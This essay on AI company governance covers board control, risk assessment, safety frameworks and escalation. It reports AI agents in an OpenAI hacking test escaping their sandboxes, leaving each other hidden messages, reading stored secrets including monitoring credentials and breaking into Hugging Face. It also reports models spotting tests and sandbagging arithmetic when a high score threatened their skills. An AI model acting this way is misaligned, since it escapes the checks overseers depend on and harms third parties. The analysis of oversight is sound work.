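OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not safety concerns, and criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who oversaw it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

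Toner gave a different account in May 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Both accounts may be partly true. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive without having a particular dangerous model in mind, but they can't oversee safety if they doubt what he tells them about it.

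The employee vote at Anthropic seems to turn this staff power into a formal right, as 凤凰网 observes. It would at least let employees support or oppose a director without threatening to destroy the company. But the vote covers only the designated seat, so if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his staff could still threaten to resign, as OpenAI's did.

### Is it safer to shut investors out?

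Supporters of founder control argue that a company needs protection from its investors to take costly precautions. An investor who plans to sell within six months gains from an early release and may have sold before anything goes wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that Anthropic's founders divided the company about evenly, so none of them has a stake large enough to resist such investors without extra votes. Anthropic also disclosed the arrangement. It asked its existing shareholders to approve it before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, and described it in the prospectus for buyers of Class A shares.

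Investors do not seem to have suffered from similar arrangements elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Companies with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it. The figures also measure only shareholder returns, not risks to anyone else.

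Protecting the founders from investors does not remove their financial incentives. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, and would still be worth about $4 billion after giving away 80 per cent of them. Anthropic must also pay for the computing power it has ordered, whoever elects its board. The Class F share protects the founders' judgement whether they are being careful or reckless. It prevents a hedge fund from hurrying them, but if they decided to race, it would also prevent a pension fund that feared a catastrophe from stopping them.

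That leaves the trust as the main internal check on the founders. Its members have no shares to lose, an advantage over OpenAI's employees in 2023. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and the law lecturer Kevin Frazier, in his interview with Stokel-Walker, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The prospectus describes a body with expertise in AI safety among other subjects, yet none of the four trustees made a career in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. Such trustees could probably recognise a dishonest chief executive but would need help to spot a weak argument that a model is safe.

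Fried's objection applies to trustees as well as founders. People whom nobody can remove may become lazy, captured or wrong, and then nobody can correct them. Fortune reports that his paper favours Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's partly because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust. That power is useful if the trustees stop doing their job, but investors have the strongest motive to use it when the trust is costing them money, which may be when it is doing its job well. The 85 per cent threshold makes investors unlikely to end the trust for that reason, but almost as unlikely to end it for incompetence.

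## Measuring what a system can do, the power it gives and the risk it carries

Founders, trustees and safety committees rely on staff to tell them how dangerous a model is before they decide whether to release it. They need an argument that starts from a particular harm and ends with an estimate of how likely that harm still is with the safeguards in place, not just a score from a hacking test.

### From a named harm to a risk report

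Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Its staff should start by describing a harm precisely enough that someone could estimate its probability. For example, a criminal gang without expert hackers might use the model to lock hospitals out of their records and demand a ransom. "Cyber risk" would be too vague. Staff can then list what the gang would have to do: get access to the model, evade its safeguards, find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and spread through the hospital's network. If gangs can already buy stolen passwords but can't find anyone to write the code, the danger would come from the model helping them write it.

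Staff then set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company must have certain safeguards. The threshold might be breaking into a realistic copy of a hospital network, without human help, in one attempt out of twenty. Staff should pick the figure before testing, since a company will be tempted to move a threshold that its new product has just crossed. They should also leave a safety margin, because abilities can improve sharply between tests.

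The testers need the tools, time and money that a serious attacker would have, and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. They also have to allow for an attacker trying repeatedly. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Even after 100 failed attempts in testing, the true success rate could still be about 3 per cent, which would give an attacker with 50 attempts a better than three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

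Suppose the model succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts and so crosses the threshold. The company could filter out hacking requests, check customers' identities, watch for suspicious accounts, or admit only trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It should also pay skilled people to try to defeat these measures. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests counting each hour of such testing according to the tester's independence and access. An hour counts in full if an independent tester can examine the model's weights, but only as a fifth of an hour if the tester can only send the model questions. A company that reported 1,000 hours of questions would get credit for at most 200. These figures are only placeholders, but leaders who hear about "1,000 hours of testing" should ask what access the testers had.

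Staff can now estimate the remaining risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 gangs try to misuse the model each year, a tenth of them get past the safeguards, and a twentieth of those go on to paralyse a hospital. That makes one attack a year on average. The company should subtract attacks that the gangs would have managed without the model, and attacks that fail because defenders used it to fix flaws first. It should also show how uncertain the result is. If each of the three figures could be three times too high or too low, the true average could be anywhere between one attack in 27 years and 27 attacks a year. The company should estimate the worst case separately, because an attack that spread through a supplier to thousands of hospitals would hardly affect the average if it were rare enough.

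Finally, the staff write a risk report or safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that companies typically use in these documents: the model cannot cause the harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if it could, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. In the hospital example, the tests have ruled out the first argument, and the third helps little because the gang supplies the bad intentions. The case for release therefore depends on the safeguards, and above all on the guess that only a tenth of gangs can evade them. A good report would make this clear, record any staff disagreement with the guess, and name the evidence that would make the company reconsider. Outsiders can then check the reasoning, as METR has done with one of Anthropic's risk reports.

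### What three companies have promised

Safety frameworks are supposed to settle some of these steps in advance. The three best-known ones treat hacking quite differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Responsible Scaling Policy, version of February 2026 | Preparedness Framework, version of April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework, version of September 2025 |
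| **Threshold for hacking** | No formal threshold | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or otherwise removes obstacles to large-scale attacks. "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Gives attackers enough help to add severe expected harm |
| **Consequence** | Leaders decide case by case | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Review of a safety case before release |
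| **Internal deployment** | Risk reports also deal with models used only inside the company | Safeguards for Critical models apply whether or not the company plans a release | Safety-case review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research |

OpenAI's description of a Critical model closely resembles what Anthropic found when it tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own framework had no threshold for hacking. The company restricted the model anyway, so a missing threshold doesn't have to lead to a reckless decision. But outsiders could not have predicted the restriction, and if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, they could not have accused it of breaking a promise.

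A threshold's usefulness also depends on how harm is defined. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's later governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack on hospitals that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the later framework but fall well short of the earlier standard.

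The frameworks are weakest on internal deployment. Google DeepMind's review covers models that could accelerate AI research, but a model that only has dangerous hacking skills could also do damage inside Google. OpenAI's safeguards during development begin only at the highest level, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested internally. Anthropic promises to report on internal use, which is useful, but a report every few months can easily arrive after staff have given a model access to important systems. Mehta says internal systems are among the "least governed" uses of AI, even though a company's own staff often get its most capable models first.

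### How the frameworks score

Working at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. They then scored each company on every criterion, giving quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

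Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere came last with 8 per cent; the median was 18. A company that matched the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of their shortfall with methods already in use. The gap between this combined best practice and the median was widest in governance, at 75 per cent against 20. In risk analysis, combined best practice scored only 39 per cent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

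Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. All scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do on loss of control instead of safeguards they had. Seven scored zero on internal audit.

The study's scores measure written promises, not behaviour. A company can break a detailed promise and keep its points, but it gets no credit for halting a dangerous training run if it never promised to. The scores also reflect whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, and they depend on the assessors' judgement. SaferAI based its criteria on a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had helped to write, so a company with a different idea of good practice could fairly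 object to them. The study was published before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, a change that might well affect the top score.

Companies with better scores may even face a greater risk of fines. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause at a stated test result. The law therefore gives companies a reason to stay vague unless it also sets a minimum standard for what they must promise.

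### The power that a capability test leaves out

A model gets the same score on a hacking test whether the company keeps it on an isolated computer or lets it run the company's network. To judge its power, leaders also need to know which systems it can reach, how long it works without anyone checking, and how many copies are running. The number of copies is easy to overlook because testers usually examine one at a time. If one copy does an engineer's work five times as fast as an engineer, a company with chips for 200 copies gains the equivalent of 1,000 engineers. With chips for 20,000 copies, it gains the equivalent of 100,000 engineers from the same model.

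Mehta proposes a simple score for the damage that a misaligned model could do:

power score = C × A × R

*C* is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. *A* is autonomy and *R* is reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widespread system in the industry. Take a model with a *C* of 100. As a public chatbot that can do little besides talk, it might have an autonomy of 0.1 and a reach of 0.9, for a risk score of 9. As a research agent inside the company, with an autonomy of 0.9 and a reach of 0.3, it would score 27, three times as high, although far fewer people would use it. Mehta would also set a minimum reach for any highly capable model, so that a company could not report zero risk just because the model was isolated on the day of the assessment.

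The score is a rough estimate. Because its scales are relative, every other model's value for *A* falls when a competitor releases a more autonomous system, even though those models can do just as much damage as before. The formula also leaves out who controls the system.

It matters who controls AI systems because people who try to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by replacing them. They worry about AI workforces that obey a single leader, secret loyalties that a developer could hide in a model, and a small group having exclusive access to the most capable systems. A model can pass every test of obedience and still be dangerous in this way, because it may be obeying the wrong person. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo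 Research, a group that tests models for deception, add in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company automating its own research could gain an enormous advantage without anyone outside noticing.

There is no accepted measure of this kind of power, but leaders can ask how many people are allowed to use the strongest model without its usual safeguards, and whether anyone outside that group reads the records of what they did. They can also track how far the company's private models are ahead of its public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Anthropic published in December 2026. They use Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. This 6.9-point lead is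 larger than the 4.7-point gain between two of its public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Governments, rivals and the company's own staff would all be obstacles to an AI company staging a coup, and some people will find the idea far-fetched. But a leader who sees only an estimate of misuse will tend to think restricting access is always the safe choice, even though it can add to the company's own power, as it arguably did with Mythos Preview.

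### Perplexity as a common yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies agree on limits to capability, which would require a measure they can all use. Ordinary tests become less useful as models approach the highest possible score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

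OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity instead. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then:

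log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Its log-perplexity is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.2, so it is about as uncertain as someone choosing between three equally likely tokens. A better model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a log-perplexity of 0.58 and a perplexity of 1.8. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss" and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

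OpenAI tested its models on internal code it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the strongest model, which looks like a small change for such a large difference in ability. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the decline has been about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years.

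Perplexity is attractive because it puts general ability into one number, keeps improving after models have saturated other tests, and is available early, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to act. But different companies' figures can't be compared directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the result depends on the test data and on how a company divides text into tokens. Anthropic's reported loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, against OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, therefore does not show that Fable is three times better at anything. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, but it cannot yet say whether those will include designing a virus or only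 better mathematics.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Figures that 机器之心 takes from the article show how much that can be:

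| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed not to go below 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity still rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would be, especially once a limit had pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

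Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the measure by changing the last phase of training so that the model predicts text a little worse but is just as useful after reinforcement learning. This would cost them almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results to make a model look worse on a broad index of useful tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make a similar point with a joke example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, but that wouldn't make anyone safer.

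His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores by any means, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments in which such mistakes could occur. He offers some evidence that stronger pretraining helps. Four Claude models, given their later training at about the same time, took an automated test for misaligned behaviour in which lower scores are better. From the smallest model to the largest, they scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67.

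This is the least convincing of the three objections. Four models from one company is a very small sample, and Kaplan concedes that the largest, Fable 5.2, also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI's opposite worry is also reasonable. As perplexity falls, its models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so human overseers have less to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

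His first two objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit, but they don't make it useless. Kaplan would keep it as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other proposals, and that it could be part of a larger system. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

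Kaplan's figures also give reason to doubt a measure that lawmakers already use. California and New York define frontier models partly by whether training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer. Anthropic wants a lower threshold, but better training methods will presumably let developers build equally capable models below that one too.

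### Models that notice, odds that nobody states, and deadlines

Fable 5.2's awareness of being tested matters beyond the argument about perplexity. If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of cases, a tenth of the real rate. Models can also hide abilities. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research found in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on arithmetic problems after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. More realistic tests help, as does comparing the results with records of real use, but those records exist only after staff or customers have started using the model.

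Most assessments also don't give a probability of disaster. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, so two companies could apply them identically while one accepted a 1 per cent chance of disaster and the other 0.01 per cent. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has published his own odds of a catastrophic loss of control. Such numbers can look more precise than they are, but directors who write down their odds can discover that they disagree by a factor of a hundred, which they might never notice if they all called the risk "low".

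Deadlines make every other weakness worse, because finding hidden abilities takes time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers of new OpenAI models had recently been given only days for work that took up to six months with GPT-4. But models now improve so quickly that a company spending three months on a thorough assessment may finish it when its staff are already using the next model, unless it delays that model too. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured, the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models falls by about 0.04 in three months, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the stronger unreleased model that OpenAI had in November.

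## How risk information reaches executives and the board

Executives and directors can act on a risk assessment only if it reaches them in time and with its worrying findings intact. That did not happen at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In late May, staff saw signs that agents in an internal test were getting around their restrictions. The agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own models were responsible.

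### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack. It ran them in "sandboxes", isolated computers meant to keep agents off the internet and, in most tests, away from one another. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from two accounts of the company's technical report, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and Fortune (2026).

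| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | Exchanged messages and reached the internet | One team noticed |
| **27 June** | Used their message board to move around the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test run |
| **4–8 July** | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Security staff opened an incident, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
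| **10–13 July** | Broke into Hugging Face, then turned on OpenAI's own network again | The company's monitors for models' reasoning were not running on this test |
| **16–17 July** | Continued to attack OpenAI's network | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| **19–21 July** | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led staff to the agents, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

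The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why messages between agents mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault and repaired it, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. An investigation later that month finally showed engineers how much the signs in May had meant. Rosenbacke and colleagues call it an audit, but OpenAI says it began with the alert on 19 July and was not a routine check. The company concedes that weak escalation contributed to the incident. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

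Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives months before the break-in, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new safeguards followed. A Chinese summary of the report, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), includes a spokesperson's response that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated channels for raising them.

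The employees seem to have identified the right weakness. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Better reporting might have helped the leaders who did not know about the message board. It would not have stopped the executives who read a warning and put the schedule first, unless the warning had also gone to someone above them.

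### Between the engineer and the board

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices in a log that a test agent has opened a web page it should not be able to reach. She has to recognise that this is important, although logs are full of odd events and a badly configured firewall would produce much the same entry. She also has to think that reporting it is worth her time. The Sun Journal reported that in 2024 OpenAI invited employees to a party for its GPT-4 Omni model before safety testing had begun, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests. Staff who believe their leaders have already chosen a launch date have less reason to report an ambiguous warning sign.

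If an employee reports an incident, her team leader has to categorize it. A "network fault" goes to engineers who will fix the network, while a "model evading its restrictions" goes to safety staff, who will ask why the model did it and whether other models do the same. OpenAI treated its July outage as a network fault.

A department head then summarises the month for an executive and reports the engineer's discovery as "three sandbox incidents, all resolved". The summary is accurate, but it leaves out that a model tried to get out of its sandbox. The executive weighs the summary against the obvious downside of delaying a launch and decides whether the board needs to hear about it.

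The chain can fail even if each of these people is fairly reliable. If serious warnings have to pass through five people and each person passes on four out of every five they receive, about a third reach the board. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who gave the final approval never learned of the disagreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

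A company has to decide in advance which events go to whom, because directors who received every alert would soon stop reading them. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. But the rule applies only after a person or program has classed the alert as severe.

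### Three lines of responsibility

Many banks and other large companies divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. The teams that build and run products are the first line and are responsible for the risks they create. A separate risk function, the second line, sets rules for those teams, monitors them and challenges their judgements. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and reports to the board.

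Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that they adopt the model. He argued that it could reveal risks that nobody is responsible for and help directors supervise managers. Under the model, the OpenAI researchers running the hacking tests would have had to report what they saw in May. Risk staff would have asked why agents were writing to each other, and could have insisted on monitoring before the tests started. Months earlier, internal auditors might have told the board that the company's best monitors did not cover some of its most dangerous tests.

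The risk function usually answers to the same executives as the teams it challenges. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Risk assessors who move into product or research teams learn more about the work but may report to managers whose plans they are supposed to question.

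After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the three lines model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. Banks had blurred who was responsible for what, and their risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. An AI company could easily repeat this, because its star researchers are famous, expensive and hard to replace, and having three lines on paper does not help a junior risk analyst contradict them.

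### What an internal auditor would do

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argued that internal auditors could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger and receive reports from whistleblowers. Most of the companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored do not promise to have an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it. Internal audit departments have traditionally concentrated on accounts, computer security and compliance, and might never examine an AI model.

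*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices. Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them, or how people make decisions. The ratings in this table come from the paper, and the questions apply its scheme to the Hugging Face case.

| Subject of the audit | A question auditors could have asked at OpenAI | Cost and disruption | How fast findings go out of date |
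|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | What do agents do when they cannot solve a task? | High | Fast |
| **Systems** | Which tests run without monitoring? | Medium | At a medium rate |
| **Governance** | Who must hear that an agent has reached the internet, and did they hear last time? | Low | Slowly |

Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can be misleading on their own. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for security incidents in 2017, but attackers still got in through a known flaw it had failed to patch.

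A company also has to choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know how it works and can see secret material without sending it outside, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it has to handle the company's secrets and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular jobs. The British online bank Monzo started with an outside provider in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. Staff who come to internal audit from a safety team should wait before auditing controls they designed.

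The chief audit executive reports to the board, which approves the audit plan. The board should also control the auditor's pay and dismissal, because an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to soften criticism. This protection is weaker in a company like Meta, where the founder can replace the directors who receive the report.

Auditors need more than policies and organisation charts. To find out whether people follow an escalation rule, they need to interview staff and read incident records. To check models and security systems, they need test results and logs, and in some cases access to the model's weights, which would be disastrous to leak. Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by providing access in supervised rooms or short, monitored sessions. OpenAI once let Apollo Research read two models' private reasoning under similar limits. If a company refuses access,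 Gomez and colleagues think the auditors should state that they can give only limited assurance.

Internal audits are a poor way to warn of urgent risks because they are infrequent and slow. Companies normally audit their riskiest areas about once a year, but major AI models arrive roughly every 110 days, and even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered a rapid review on 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet, it would have finished between 7 and 21 July. By then the agents were about to break into Hugging Face or had already done so. An audit can still find gaps in a company's monitoring, provided that it takes place well before an incident.

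Schuett acknowledges that auditing slows work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that an audit's value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. Few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and the safety staff they would interview are already short of time. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies asks signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, but they can do so without setting up an audit department.

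### A board report worth reading

A board report should cover each of the company's strongest models, including any that only employees use. For each one, directors need to know what it can do, which systems it can reach, how likely serious harm is with the current safeguards, and what staff have not tested. They also need a list of overdue repairs and a plain account of the worst incidents and near misses. Directors would learn almost nothing about the 27 June incident from an entry that read "One sandbox alert, resolved." A better entry would be "Agents in a hacking test used an unauthorised message board to move around our network. On-call staff let the test continue."

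Quarterly reports are too slow by themselves. A board that met in mid-May and again in mid-August would have missed the entire Hugging Face episode, from first sighting to public announcement. A safety committee could meet monthly and receive a short report before any hard-to-reverse decision, and its chair should hear about a serious incident the same day.

The report should record disagreement in the words of the people who disagree. The decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would include each challenge, whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would see the challengers' names, but the public would not. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of times someone stopped a model. If a year of reports contains no disagreement,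 directors should suspect that someone has edited it out or that staff are afraid to disagree.

Directors also need time with safety staff without executives present. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet internal auditors separately from management, and boards could do the same with the people who test models. These meetings should include some ordinary engineers, since the head of safety is often an executive too and may already have softened the message. Directors could ask each person which recent decision they would have made differently. Private meetings might have been particularly informative at OpenAI. According to 杨, employees said that its president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily decisions on security. They also said that Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved, so directors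 who questioned only him might have learned very little.

### What directors need to know

Some directors must know enough about AI to notice when an answer is evasive, though they don't have to be able to train a model. A director who knows machine learning can ask how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities and whether the model detected that it was being tested. Someone who has run computer security would ask how agents could get out of a sandbox and who would find out. Experience in aviation or nuclear power also helps because people in those industries study near misses rather than treating them as successes.

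Since the Enron scandal, American listed companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, explain why. A similar disclosure about AI safety expertise would cost almost nothing. OpenAI could name Kolter and Christiano, and Anthropic might have to explain why none of its trustees has made a career in the field.

A single expert can also give the other directors an excuse not to use their own judgement. If six directors always defer to the seventh, the board has in effect delegated its judgement to one person, and executives only have to persuade that person or wait for them to leave. Two experts who sometimes disagree are much more useful, and the other directors should know enough to follow their argument.

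### Going round the chain of command

Some warnings will not reach executives or the board through the normal reporting chain, particularly when they concern the people in it. Boeing's settlement with its shareholders after the 737 MAX crashes required the company to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsperson outside the usual hierarchy. Staff working on aircraft certification could take concerns to the ombudsperson.

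California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, goes further for AI. Large developers must let staff who work on serious risks report dangers anonymously, and must send whoever made the report monthly updates on the company's response. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. Few other rules require staff warnings to reach the board. Anonymity offers little protection, though, when only a few people could have seen the evidence.

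The same act forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to certain people, including the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect warnings to journalists or outside evaluators. Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they are little help to an employee who warns about a dangerous but legal experiment.

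Private contracts can also keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, although he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the threat to people's shares and had not known about it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

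The dispute came just after two of OpenAI's senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Some safety-minded colleagues saw Sutskever's departure as a setback, according to a *New York Times* report in the NZ Herald. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to give up such agreements, to create an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings when other routes failed. California's law now provides part of the anonymous route.

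Even without a contract, a company can discourage staff from raising concerns. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had invited to examine the agents' behaviour. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

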